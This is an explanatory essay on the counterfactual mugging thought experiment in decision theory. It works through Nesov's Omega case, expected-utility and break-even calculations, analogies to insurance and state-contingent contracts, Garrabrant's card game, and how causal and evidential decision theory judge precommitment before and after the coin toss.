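# Counterfactual mugging and why precommitment trades utility across possible worlds

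## What is the counterfactual mugging?

The counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose under uncertainty. A very reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for $100 and offers nothing in return. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 on tails. You learn about the arrangement after the coin has come up tails, and must decide whether to pay.

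Decision theorists use the case to distinguish between theories of rational choice, because the theories give different answers. The entry on the problem at LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, describes general agreement that anyone who can commit in advance to paying should do so. The dispute is over whether someone who never had that chance should pay. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about, recommends making the commitment before the toss but refusing to pay afterwards if no commitment was made.

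### Nesov's case

Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in March 2009 in a short LessWrong post, *Counterfactual Mugging*. He called the predictor Omega, a name readers knew from *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. There, Omega is a superintelligence from another galaxy that offers you two boxes and puts a million dollars in the closed one only if it has predicted that you will take that box alone.

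In Nesov's story, Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin and that the coin came up tails, then asks you for $100. Your choice will affect nothing else in reality. Omega adds that if the coin had come up heads, it would have given you $10,000, provided that you would have paid on tails. The request resembles a mugging because a stranger wants your money and you get nothing for it. The "counterfactual" part is the $10,000, which you could have received only if the coin had come up heads.

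In Nesov's version, the request comes when the coin lands tails, and this report follows that convention. Some later versions swap heads and tails, which doesn't change the problem in substance but can easily confuse readers.

Here is the case as a game tree:

```
Coin toss
|
+-- TAILS (probability 1/2): Omega asks you for $100
|     |
|     +-- you pay ............................. -$100
|     +-- you refuse ..........................  $0
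|
+-- HEADS (probability 1/2): Omega predicts your answer on tails
      |
      +-- it predicts that you would pay ...... +$10,000
      +-- it predicts that you would refuse ...  $0
```

In the lower half of this tree, where the coin lands heads, you make no move. Omega works out what you would do at the upper fork, which you never reach on heads, and pays you accordingly. This is unusual because in an ordinary game, what you receive at the end of a branch depends on the moves players make along that branch.

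So it helps to separate an act from a policy. An act is one thing done on one occasion, such as handing over $100 now. A policy is a rule that fixes what you do in each situation you might meet, including situations that never arise. "Pay if Omega asks" is a policy, and you can have it even if the coin lands heads and Omega never asks. A possible world, in turn, is a complete way things could have gone, and two of them matter here, one for each result of the coin. Assuming that Omega predicts correctly, each policy has one result in each world:

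| Policy | Tails world | Heads world |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 |

### What the stipulations rule out

Most people who meet the case for the first time look for a way out of it, and Nesov's stipulations close the obvious exits.

Omega is completely honest. Otherwise, the sensible reply to a stranger with this story would be that there was no coin and no prize, and at least one commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* did respond with disbelief. Nesov wants you to take as certain both how the coin landed and what Omega would have done if it had landed the other way. Refusing out of suspicion may be good advice for real life, but it doesn't address the puzzle.

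Omega can also tell what you would do on tails even when the coin lands heads, so you can't pass for a payer on heads while planning to refuse on tails. The problem remains even if the predictor is fallible, as long as being a payer raises your chance of the prize enough to justify risking $100. Omega doesn't have to run a full copy of your mind either. As one reply in the thread points out, it might be enough to know which decision theory you follow.

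The offer comes once, and you will never see Omega again. If it came every week, paying would be an ordinary investment, which one commenter compared to buying a financial instrument that gains in value. According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prolific writer on these problems, observed that most people say they would pay once Omega is a regular part of the environment and often asks such questions.

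A more everyday story from the comments shows how much the one-off condition matters. A prize company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 draw, and two tickets remain, one of them the winner. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one on your behalf. He picks the loser, and later he asks you for his $100 back. Several people felt that you owe it to him. Another commenter objected that Bob is a friend, so repaying him maintains the friendship and encourages him to do you similar favours. A further reply was that the story lacks the crucial link, because it doesn't specify that Bob would have withheld the winnings from someone who wouldn't have repaid him. Nesov's version includes that link and removes the friendship.

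You also learn of the deal only after the toss. Had you known earlier, you could have precommitted, which means taking a step beforehand that settles or forces what you do later. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if Omega asks for $100 and you don't pay. On tails you would then be choosing between losing $100 and losing $1,000, and every theory can handle that choice. Other precommitments leave you no choice at all. Writing about Newcomb's two-box problem, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that agents who have bound themselves to a plan don't decide anything when the moment comes; they carry out the plan. Both kinds of precommitment remove the hard question, so Nesov stipulates that no contract or binding resolution is in place when Omega turns up.

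The last way to avoid the problem concerns the coin, and Nesov addressed it in a postscript. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, and each branch has a weight, or measure. If a quantum event settled the toss, half of reality by weight would contain a version of you who gets the $10,000 because you are someone who would pay. Paying would then seem more like giving up money for someone who exists. So Nesov asks the reader to assume that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in the overwhelming share of branches, so that no sizeable part of reality receives the prize, and to disregard the small share where it lands differently.

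According to the thread, a deterministic coin only has to be fair for you. Your prior, meaning the probabilities you hold before learning a given fact, has to put heads and tails at one half each. Omega may know the result in advance, and may even be talking about a toss it will make in a thousand years. One commenter added that Omega's foreknowledge of the coin must not influence whether it sets up the bet, which does seem necessary. If Omega only played when it knew the coin would land tails, nobody would ever collect $10,000, and a person who understood this would have no reason to commit even before the toss.

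### The beggar and the god

In 2007, before Nesov's version, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported a similar problem devised by Josh von Korff, then a graduate student in physics at Berkeley. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* quoted the report. In the problem, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god on the road each day. The traveller can give the beggar a penny or walk on. The god gives the traveller a gold coin if, and only if, the traveller would have given a penny if a beggar had been there instead.

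Meeting the beggar corresponds to the coin landing tails, and meeting the god corresponds to heads. A traveller who meets the beggar and cares only about his own money seems to have no reason to give up the penny, because there is no god on the road that day. Von Korff's rule recommends giving it anyway. Under this rule, you plan all your future decisions now, choosing the plan with the highest expected utility by your current judgment, and then stick to it. Easwaran found it very odd that the traveller gives away a penny in the actual world so that his closest counterpart, in a world where the god came by, receives gold. Easwaran also granted that this seems to be the best overall plan from the point of view of someone who doesn't yet know whom he will meet.

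Von Korff also remarked that if people could get food only in this way, everyone would see the generous doing well and generosity would spread. That is plausible, but it depends on repetition, which Nesov's version lacks. The traveller walks the road every day, so over a long life the same person who gives up the pennies also receives the gold coins, whereas Nesov's agent gets only one toss and has already lost it.

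### The same problem with cards

*Embedded Agency* (2019) replaces the stranger's offer with a card game that it treats as equivalent to Nesov's problem. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who can predict how Alice behaves but can't see a hidden card, then states his probability *p* that the card is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob loses *p*² if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² if it is high, which gives him a reason to state his honest estimate.

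Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she shows her card whenever it is low, Bob can infer from her silence that it is high, so he says 1 and she loses a dollar. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she stays silent on both cards, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents each time. Staying silent on a low card therefore costs her 25 cents in the world she is in but saves her 75 cents in the world where the card was high.

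*Embedded Agency* uses the term "observation counterfactual" for what Alice has to do here, which is to imagine how things would be if she had observed something else. The card game comes from Scott Garrabrant, who, according to LessWrong, prefers it to the original because Omega's offer feels like an attempt to trick you. In the card game, the player brings the situation on herself by wanting to keep a secret. That seems a fair point in its favour, because a reader who distrusts Omega can still see why Alice might want to be able to keep one.

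### Before and after the toss

The standard way to compare the two rows of Nesov's table is by expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent, and with sums like these dollars can stand in for it. You multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

expected utility = (probability of tails × utility on tails) + (probability of heads × utility on heads)

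Before the toss, heads and tails each have a probability of one half, and paying has an expected value $4,950 higher than refusing. Then Omega tells you that the coin landed tails. Updating means replacing your prior with probabilities that take this new fact into account. Since Omega never lies, the probability of tails becomes 1 and that of heads becomes 0. The heads payoff no longer affects the expected value, so paying is now worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. Paying is therefore better ex ante, judged before the result is known, and worse ex post, judged after it.

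With these stakes, refusing has the higher expected value only if the probability of tails is above 100/101, or about 99 per cent. A rumour that the coin landed tails would not justify that much confidence, but Omega's word does. Because Omega is honest, you can believe it would have paid the prize on heads, but you also have to believe that the coin landed tails, which makes paying look pointless.

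Thinking in policies doesn't remove the difficulty by itself. The second sum compared the same two policies as the first, but refusing still came out ahead because the sum used the updated probabilities. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the general point that to act as you would ideally have precommitted to act, you must choose a rule instead of a single decision, and you must also stop conditioning on what you have observed. The second requirement is harder to accept, because setting aside a fact you know for certain is normally a mistake.

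The people who replied to *Counterfactual Mugging* split along this line. One would have agreed to the deal while the chances were even, but wrote, "Now that they're 1 and 0, I have no reason to agree." Another asked readers to imagine that the coin had landed heads and Omega came to apologise, explaining that you would have had $10,000 if it hadn't foreseen that you would refuse to pay on tails. You would certainly wish then that you had been a payer, and before the toss that visit was as likely as the one you got. But the coin landed tails, and the only gain that could justify giving up your $100 lies in a world where it landed heads.

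## Why is a commitment to pay a trade between possible worlds?

Someone who commits to paying Omega accepts a worse result in the tails world in exchange for a better one in the heads world. Each policy can be written as a pair of results, with tails first and heads second. Refusing gives ($0, $0) and paying gives (−$100, +$10,000). The agent would prefer ($0, +$10,000), but no policy produces it, because Omega foresees who would refuse on tails and doesn't reward them on heads.

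The agent receives only one number from the pair, never the sum ($9,900) or the average ($4,950). To choose between the pairs, the agent therefore needs a rule for weighing one world against the other. The standard rule is expected utility, which weights each world by its prior probability.

### The $4,950 and the break-even rule

If dollars stand in for utility and the coin is fair, the two policies compare as follows:

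value of paying = ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = −$50 + $5,000 = $4,950

value of refusing = ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

Nesov gives the same sum in *Counterfactual Mugging*. The sum is ex ante, but a person can work it out even if she first hears of Omega after the toss. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024; CDT is causal decision theory) describes the ex ante question as what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier time, which may be hypothetical. The $4,950 is the value of a commitment made at that time.

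The same comparison works for any stakes. Call the cost on tails *c*, the prize on heads *g* and the prior probability of heads *p*. Paying is then worth *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *c*, and refusing is worth nothing, so the commitment is a good one if

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

With Nesov's stakes this becomes 10,000*p* > 100 − 100*p*, so *p* must be above 1/101, which is just under 1 per cent. If you believed before the toss that the coin would land tails 99 times in 100, committing would still be worth $1 on average, since a 1 per cent chance of $10,000 is worth $100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing $100 costs $99.

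Dividing both sides of the rule by *p* × *c* gives another way to read it:

*g* / *c* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

On the left is the number of heads dollars that each tails dollar buys. On the right are the prior odds against heads. So the prior odds set the lowest rate of exchange at which the trade is worth making, whatever the right source for those odds may be. Here is the prize that would justify risking $100 at several priors:

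| Prior probability of heads | Prize needed |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | more than $100 |
| 1/4 | more than $300 |
| 1/10 | more than $900 |
| 1/101 | more than $10,000 |

With a fair coin, the trade is worth making at any rate better than one for one. Omega offers a hundred for one, which is why most people readily endorse the commitment in advance.

### When Omega makes mistakes

A generous rate also leaves a lot of room for prediction error. Suppose that Omega is right with probability *q* for both payers and refusers. A payer still loses $100 on tails. On heads, a payer receives the prize with probability *q*, and a refuser receives it by mistake with probability 1 − *q*.

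value of paying = ½ × (−$100) + ½ × *q* × $10,000 = $5,000*q* − $50

value of refusing = ½ × (1 − *q*) × $10,000 = $5,000 − $5,000*q*

Paying is worth more than refusing when 10,000*q* is greater than 5,050, which means Omega's accuracy, *q*, must be above 0.505. At exactly 0.505, both policies are worth $2,475. If Omega is right nine times in ten, paying is worth $4,450 and refusing is worth $500.

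So a predictor barely better than a coin toss would be accurate enough, but only because the prize is so large. If Omega offered $200 instead of $10,000, it would have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time, and if it offered $101, more than about 99.5 per cent.

The value of committing depends on how much more likely a payer is than a refuser to get the prize on heads. At Nesov's stakes, the difference has to be more than one percentage point for committing to be worthwhile. The assumption that Omega is equally accurate about both kinds of people obscures this. If Omega took everyone for a payer, it would be right about every payer it met, but committing would gain you nothing because refusers would collect the same prize. Calling Omega reliable must therefore mean that it can tell payers and refusers apart.

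### Trading money and trading utility

So far a dollar has counted the same in both worlds, however rich or poor the agent is. But losing $100 hurts most people much more if it is nearly all they have. A common way to represent this is to let utility be the logarithm of wealth. Each doubling of wealth then adds the same amount of utility, whether it is from $100 to $200 or from $1 million to $2 million.

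Take an agent with wealth *W*, a fair coin and a predictor who makes no mistakes. Committing is better if

½ ln(*W* − 100) + ½ ln(*W* + 10,000) > ln *W*

Doubling both sides and undoing the logarithms turns this into

(*W* − 100) × (*W* + 10,000) > *W*²

When you multiply out the left side, the *W*² terms cancel, leaving 9,900*W* > 1,000,000. So the standard offer is worth taking once *W* exceeds about $101. A person with $102 should commit, even though tails would leave her with $2. At the threshold, paying on tails divides your wealth by 100 and the prize on heads multiplies it by 100, and for an agent with logarithmic utility these changes balance exactly.

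If the prize is cut to $101, the commitment still gains 50 cents on average, but the condition becomes (*W* − 100) × (*W* + 101) > *W*², which simplifies to *W* > 10,100. An agent with $1,000 should turn this offer down, because losing $100 would lower her utility by about 0.105 units, while winning $101 would raise it by only about 0.096. An agent with $20,000 should accept the same offer.

This is why it is more accurate to describe the commitment as trading utility than as trading money. In terms of utility, the rule is to commit if

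*p* × (utility gained on heads) > (1 − *p*) × (utility lost on tails)

When the trade is measured in utility, the prior odds set the rate of exchange for every agent, rich or poor, but in dollars they do so only for someone who values an extra dollar equally in both worlds. The case for committing therefore depends on the stakes. Someone with $1,000 who won't commit for a $101 prize may understand the problem and decline because the possible loss matters more to them than the prize.

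Expected utility theory allows us to add the loss in one world to the gain in the other partly because the two never occur in the same life. The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained this in a footnote in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). Two goods that you consume together, such as bread and butter, can make each other more or less valuable. But a person who faces two possible states of the world will receive the consequences of only one, so the consequences cannot interact. You can therefore value each separately, weight it by its probability and add the results.

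Omega does connect the worlds in another way, because what you can get on heads depends on what you would do on tails. But once you have the $10,000, its value to you doesn't depend on what you would have lost on tails.

### Contracts that pay in only one state

Economists have a well-developed theory of such trades. They call each way the world might turn out a state, and they study claims that deliver something in only one state, such as a promise of a bushel of corn if next summer is dry. Hirshleifer credits Kenneth Arrow with the idea of treating these claims as commodities that people can buy and sell, and Gerard Debreu with extending it to many periods. *Risk Bearing and the Insurance Market* equates Arrow's basic security with an insurance policy that pays one unit of money only if a given state occurs.

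These economists' vocabulary fits Nesov's case well, though none of them was writing about predictors. A person who commits to paying Omega gives up 100 claims that each pay a dollar if the coin lands tails and acquires 10,000 claims that each pay a dollar if it lands heads.

The theory also explains what such claims should cost. In Hirshleifer's example, everyone has 100 units of corn now and will later have either 200 units, in state *a*, or 80 units, in state *b*. State *a* has a probability of 0.6, and utility is logarithmic. The price of a claim is the probability of its state multiplied by the marginal utility of corn in that state (the value of a little more of it), divided by the marginal utility of corn now. A claim to one unit of corn in state *a* therefore costs 0.3 units of present corn, and a claim to one unit in state *b* costs 0.5. The claim on state *b* costs more, even though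 that state is less likely, because corn would be scarce there. HET Website's *Equilibrium with State-Contingent Markets* also uses probability and marginal utility to describe an efficient bargain between two people. The ratio of probability-weighted marginal utilities in the different states has to be the same for both people.

Before Omega's offer, the agent is equally rich in both worlds and the coin is fair, so for small amounts, a dollar in the heads world is worth as much to her as a dollar in the tails world. Omega offers her 100 dollars in the heads world for each dollar she commits to pay in the tails world.

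Fire insurance is a familiar contract of this kind. A household might have $200,000, including a $150,000 house with a 1 per cent chance of burning down this year, and be offered full cover for $2,000. Compared with going uninsured, buying the policy leaves the household $2,000 worse off in the world with no fire and $148,000 better off in the world with one, for an average loss of $500. With logarithmic utility, it should buy the policy anyway, because the risk of fire lowers its expected utility by about 0.014, while the premium lowers it by only about 0.010.

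The comparison with Omega's offer holds only in part, because insurance reduces risk and Omega's offer adds it. Insurance moves money into a world where the household would badly need it. Omega's deal starts from equal wealth in both worlds and makes the agent poorer in one and richer in the other. An agent who dislikes risk therefore has an extra reason to insure her house but also to be wary of Omega, as the $101 prize illustrates. In this respect the commitment is closer to a bet at very good odds.

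Insurance and the commitment both cost money and may return nothing. After a year without a fire, the household has spent $2,000 and received nothing. Few people would call buying the policy a mistake, and nobody has to believe in another world where the house burned down to see why it was sensible. But the household made its decision before it knew how the year would go.

### How news can ruin the bargain

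Hirshleifer's paper is best known for an argument about why that timing matters. Suppose that Ann will harvest 150 bushels if the summer is wet and 50 if it is dry, that Ben will harvest the reverse, and that wet and dry are equally likely. If they agree in advance that whoever does better will give the other 50 bushels, each is certain to have 100. Without the agreement, each faces a gamble that, with logarithmic utility, is worth only as much as a certain 87 bushels or so, so both gain from agreeing.

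Suppose a forecaster who is never wrong announces, before Ann and Ben have agreed on anything, that the summer will be wet. Ann now has no reason to promise Ben 50 bushels, so they make no agreement. So before the announcement, each of them would have given up as much as 13 bushels to keep the forecaster quiet. Hirshleifer draws the same conclusion for a community of risk-averse people, who would pay an informed outsider to withhold the news until they had traded.

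Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. Hatchondo (2005) explains in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* that people can't insure against events that are no longer uncertain, and credits the original insight to Jacques Drèze. He also cites a survey of families with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer, in which 57 per cent of those interviewed turned down a free genetic test. They gave the possible loss of their health insurance as one reason.

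The forecast does no harm if Ann and Ben sign before they hear it. Hirshleifer also points out that early news can be useful if people can still change what they produce. For example, a forecast before planting might help both farmers choose a better crop. *The Two Faces of Information* describes the same tension in a more recent economic model, in which public information weakens insurance through markets but helps people protect themselves against shocks.

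Omega's announcement that the coin landed tails has much the same result as the forecast, because it eliminates the $4,950 that a commitment was worth beforehand. Someone who cares only about expected dollars and knows she would refuse to pay after hearing "tails" should be willing to pay up to $4,950 for a chance to commit before the toss.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a paper proposing an alternative to causal decision theory, calls it a commonplace of economics that a fully rational agent never expects new information to leave her worse off. This holds when the information only helps the agent choose and nobody else's behaviour depends on it. In Hirshleifer's corn example, a person who secretly learns the coming state can trade on it, which raises her expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns it at once, nobody gains, because they all hold the same amounts and have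 no trades to make. When their holdings differ, as Ann's and Ben's do, the public news can make them all worse off in expectation.

In the counterfactual mugging, the news that the coin landed tails can hurt you even if nobody else hears it. Omega bases the heads payment on how you would respond to hearing "tails". If you would refuse to pay, you lose the prize on heads, even though you never hear "tails" in that world.

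Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, compares committing to pay with buying insurance, under the heading "Insurance sold too late". He thinks any reasonable agent will turn itself into one that pays if it considers the problem early enough. But if it first considers the problem on hearing that the coin landed tails, he thinks it gains nothing by paying.

Armstrong then describes a case in which Omega tells you that there was an even chance of your having been born with radically different values, and you have to decide whether to do anything to promote those values. You could not have made a deal about this beforehand, because there was no "you" to make it. As he writes, "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late". You can describe a point of view from which the deal would have been attractive, but unlike someone who buys ordinary insurance, you never occupied it.

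### What enforces the deal

Ann and Ben's agreement has to be enforceable as well as well timed. When the wet summer comes, Ann would rather keep her 50 bushels, but she hands them over because a court can enforce the contract. An insurer likewise has to pay for the burnt house because it signed a policy. Nesov's agent has signed nothing, so no court will order her to pay if she keeps her $100 on tails.

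The payment also comes at a different point than an insurance premium. A household pays its premium before anyone knows whether there will be a fire, so it has paid in either case. Omega asks for the $100 only after the coin has landed, and only on tails. Handing it over doesn't cause anything to happen in the heads world, and it doesn't fund the $10,000.

Omega also differs from a normal trading partner because it expects to lose $4,950 on every committed payer it meets. An insurer expects to make money on its policies, and Ann and Ben both benefit from their agreement. A market trade goes ahead because both sides want it to, whereas Nesov stipulates that Omega will keep its word.

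Only Omega's reading of your disposition, meaning how you are inclined to act if it asks, connects the two worlds. If you commit before Omega reads you, the connection is ordinary causation. Your commitment leads you to pay on tails and leads Omega to predict on heads that you would have paid. Because both effects have the same earlier cause, committing can improve your prospects without either world influencing the other.

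Nesov's contract with a third party shows that this takes little extra enforcement. His penalty is $1,000, but any penalty above $100 would make paying the cheaper option on tails. Omega can foresee that, so it pays the prize on heads. The agent never pays the penalty in either world, so the contract costs her only any fee the third party charges.

If Omega couldn't read you at all, the contract would lose you money on average, because you would still have to pay on tails but would be no more likely than a refuser to get the prize on heads. Omega's ability to tell payers from refusers takes the place of the court, and the contract is worth making only if Omega's accuracy is above 0.505.

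### Keeping a secret at cards

Scott Garrabrant's card game has the same structure. Alice has a card that is either high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob loses *p*² dollars if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² dollars if it is high.

Bob's rule rewards honesty. If he thinks the card is as likely to be high as low, saying ½ costs him 25 cents whichever it is, while saying 0.8 would cost him 34 cents on average and saying 1 would cost him 50. In general, if he believes the card is high with probability *r* and says *p*, his expected loss is *r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *r*. Alice wants Bob's number to be as low as possible, whether or not it is accurate.

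Showing only low cards loses nothing if the card is low and $1 if it is high, while hiding every card loses $0.25 either way. Committing to hide low cards therefore costs 25 cents if the card is low and saves 75 cents if it is high. Because the two cards are equally likely, the commitment is worth making, though its three-to-one ratio of gain to loss is much less generous than Omega's.

She would most like the result (0, −$0.25), but to get it she would have to show her low cards while Bob still believed that she hides every card. Bob is too good at reasoning about her to believe that. Compromises don't help her either. If she shows half of her low cards, an unshown card is high two times in three, so Bob says ⅔. She then loses about 44 cents whenever she hides a card, and 33 cents on average. That is better than showing every low card, but worse than showing none.

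Changing the odds affects the two cases differently. If the probability of a high card is *h* and Alice shows every low card, she loses $1 whenever the card is high, so her expected loss is *h* dollars. If she hides every card, Bob says *h* and she loses *h*² dollars each time. Since *h*² is smaller than *h* whenever *h* is between 0 and 1, hiding is always the better policy. With Omega, by contrast, the commitment stops being worthwhile once heads is unlikely enough, because the cost on tails stays at $100. In the card game, hiding a low card costs less as high cards become rarer, because Bob is less suspicious of a hidden card. If one card in ten is high, hiding a low card costs Alice 1 cent.

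The card game is also closer to real insurance than Omega's offer is. By always hiding her cards, Alice exchanges an even chance of losing $1 for a certain loss of 25 cents, which is half of a fair premium. If she dislikes risk, she has a further reason to hide her cards, whereas disliking risk would be a reason to hesitate over Omega's offer. Unlike a real insurer, though, Bob never agreed to cover her. He loses 25 cents a game when she hides her cards, and would lose nothing if she always showed her low ones.

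According to *Embedded Agency*, Alice would want to commit visibly, before the draw, to keeping her card hidden. People who refuse to confirm or deny a rumour are in a similar position. If the rumour is true, their silence protects them only if they would also have stayed silent had it been false, when a denial would have been easy.

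## What does causal decision theory say before and after the toss?

Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should commit to paying before the toss, but refuse to pay after tails if you haven't committed. Both verdicts come from the same formula, and they differ because you can influence less after the toss than before it.

### Lewis's formula

The philosopher David Lewis published the best-known version of the theory in 1981. He begins the paper, available in reprint as Lewis (2012), *Causal decision theory*, by remarking that decision theory in its most familiar form never mentions causes. It manages without the idea that the best act is the one the agent believes will do most to bring about good results. Lewis's formula brings causes back in:

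U(*A*) = the sum, over every hypothesis *K*, of P(*K*) × V(*AK*)

Here *A* is an act, and each *K* is a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things you care about depend on what you do now. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella might consider two hypotheses. In the first, it will rain and only the umbrella would keep her dry. In the second, it will stay fine and the umbrella would be a nuisance. P(*K*) is her probability that a hypothesis is true, and V(*AK*) is the value of doing *A* if it is. For each act, she multiplies P(*K*) by V(*AK*) for every hypothesis and adds up the results. She then chooses the act with the highest total.

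Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, compares how the theory's founders defined these hypotheses. For Lewis, each *K* gives the chances of the various results if you were to do each available act. Brian Skyrms instead took each *K* to describe the causally relevant "factors outside our influence at the time of decision". Gallow proves that, under some fairly technical assumptions, the two versions assign every act the same value. Skyrms's version is easier to apply to Omega's offer, because what lies outside your influence changes over time.

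The word "counterfactual" can mislead here because most founders of CDT also used counterfactuals, but theirs were about acts, such as what would happen if I paid. Omega's is about what would have happened if the coin had landed heads. A causal decision theorist can believe everything Omega says about that and still give it no weight, since nothing she does now can change how the coin landed.

### The verdict after tails

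Once Omega has told you the result, every hypothesis you still take seriously has the coin already down on tails. You may be unsure what Omega predicted about you, which leaves two hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Tails, and Omega would have given you the prize on heads | −$100 | $0 |
| Tails, and Omega would not have given you the prize on heads | −$100 | $0 |

Let *m* be your probability for the first row. Then

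U(pay) = *m* × (−$100) + (1 − *m*) × (−$100) = −$100

U(refuse) = *m* × $0 + (1 − *m*) × $0 = $0

Neither the unknown *m* nor the size of the prize affects CDT's advice, which would be the same if Omega had offered $10 million on heads. The calculation assumes that you are the person with the $100 and not a simulation that Omega is running to make its prediction. Some defenders of CDT question this assumption.

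### Why evidential decision theory refuses too

Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by how good the news of doing it would be. Its formula is the same as Lewis's formula for CDT, except that it replaces P(*K*), your probability for a hypothesis *K*, with P(*K* given *A*), your probability for *K* given that you do *A*.

That difference leads EDT and CDT to recommend opposite choices in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the open box holds $1,000 and the predictor is right 99 times in 100. Taking only the closed box is then strong evidence that it contains $1 million, so under EDT that choice has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both boxes. CDT recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and the open one adds $1,000 in either case.

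One might therefore expect EDT to pay Omega. Paying is, after all, excellent evidence that Omega would have rewarded you on heads. If Omega never errs, the first row of the table has probability 1 given that you pay, and probability 0 given that you refuse. But paying gives −$100 in both rows, and refusing gives $0 in both, so shifting probability between them changes nothing:

V(pay) = 1 × (−$100) + 0 × (−$100) = −$100

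V(refuse) = 0 × $0 + 1 × $0 = $0

You learn by paying that you are the kind of person Omega rewards when the coin lands heads. That would be good news if heads were still possible, but you are already certain that the coin landed tails.

EDT gives similar advice in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) takes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. You can see whether the million is there before you choose, so your choice gives you no further evidence about it, and EDT recommends taking both boxes whatever you see. The predictor foresees this and leaves out the million. Meacham points out that someone who follows EDT and can bind herself before looking will bind herself to taking one box.

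### What CDT recommends beforehand

Now suppose that Omega has not yet examined you, and that you know the terms and can sign Nesov's contract, with its $1,000 penalty. The acts to compare are signing and not signing.

To value signing and not signing, a causal decision theorist first has to work out what she would do later. On tails, she pays if she has signed, to avoid the penalty, and refuses if she hasn't. Decision theorists call this way of reasoning, from the last choice back to the first, the sophisticated approach. Omega can reason the same way, so signing leads it to predict payment and not signing leads it to predict refusal. With a fair coin, signing has an expected value of $4,950 and not signing has an expected value of $0.

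This calculation includes the prize, unlike the one made after tails, because you can still influence Omega's prediction. In Skyrms's terms, the prediction is not yet one of the factors outside your control.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) argue in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* that people who follow CDT should welcome any chance to bind themselves, even in cases without a predictor. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another. God will expel her from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many. If Eve believes that her choice about one piece doesn't influence her other choices, taking that piece is always better than leaving it, so she takes them all and is expelled.

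Meacham assigns a utility of 1 to Eve's eating the whole apple and −10 to her expulsion, so she ends up with −9. If she could bind herself at the start to taking only the first hundred pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in the Garden.

Most stories about binding involve someone who expects to change for the worse. Ulysses, for example, had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would distort his wishes. Eve's wishes never change, and Arntzenius and colleagues think each of her choices is rational. They say people in her position suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

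A causal decision theorist can likewise say that an agent who meets Omega unprepared was unlucky to have no contract but still right to refuse to pay. Meacham calls the general form of this defence the Binding Principle and argues against it.

### Binding and paying are different options

Causal decision theorists see no contradiction between the two verdicts because they concern choices with different effects. Signing before the toss affects both what you will do on tails and what Omega predicts, while paying after the toss affects only how much money you have.

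A model from Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes the difference easy to see. Sjölander represents a decision problem as a list of equations, each stating what causes one variable. To find the causal effect of an act, you delete the equation for the act, set the act to a chosen value, and work out what follows. He applies the method to Newcomb's problem and to the smoking lesion, a case in which a genetic condition makes people likelier both to smoke and to get cancer. He doesn't apply it to the counterfactual mugging, but Omega's game fits the format:

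| Variable | What determines it |
|---|---|
| Your rule for responding to Omega | Your history, including any contract |
| The coin | Chance |
| Omega's prediction | Your rule |
| Your act on tails | Your rule |
| Your money | The coin, the prediction and your act |

Setting the act to "pay" doesn't change your rule or Omega's prediction, so on tails the only effect is that you lose $100. Setting the rule to "pay if asked" changes both the act and the prediction. You can set the rule by signing the contract before you know how the coin landed.

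According to the 2009 LessWrong post *precommitting to paying omega*, nuclear deterrence has the same structure. Before a war, you benefit if your enemy predicts that you would retaliate, because this may prevent an attack. After an attack, killing millions of civilians on the other side helps nobody. The parallel isn't exact, because a convincing threat makes an attack less likely, whereas your commitment doesn't change how Omega's coin lands. But a government that reasoned causally would have the same motive to arrange its retaliation in advance.

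### Would a firm resolution be enough?

Nesov's contract works by changing the payoffs. A person might instead hope that resolving to pay is enough. Meacham distinguishes two senses of "being able to bind yourself". In the first, you have an extra option that takes you straight to the outcome of a plan, without further choices. In the second, you have the willpower to carry out whatever you planned.

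He points out that the second kind can't help an agent who follows standard decision theory at every step. A plan that agrees with the theory doesn't change what she does, and she can't carry out one that disagrees without ceasing to follow the theory. So someone who resolves to pay Omega and then consults CDT after the coin lands tails will find that she should break her resolution, and Omega will have foreseen this.

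Resolutions do influence real people, though, and even a weak one has some value at Nesov's stakes. Suppose that a resolution gives you a probability *s* of paying on tails, and that Omega, which never errs, therefore has the same probability of giving you the prize on heads. The resolution is then worth

½ × *s* × (−$100) + ½ × *s* × $10,000 = $4,950*s*

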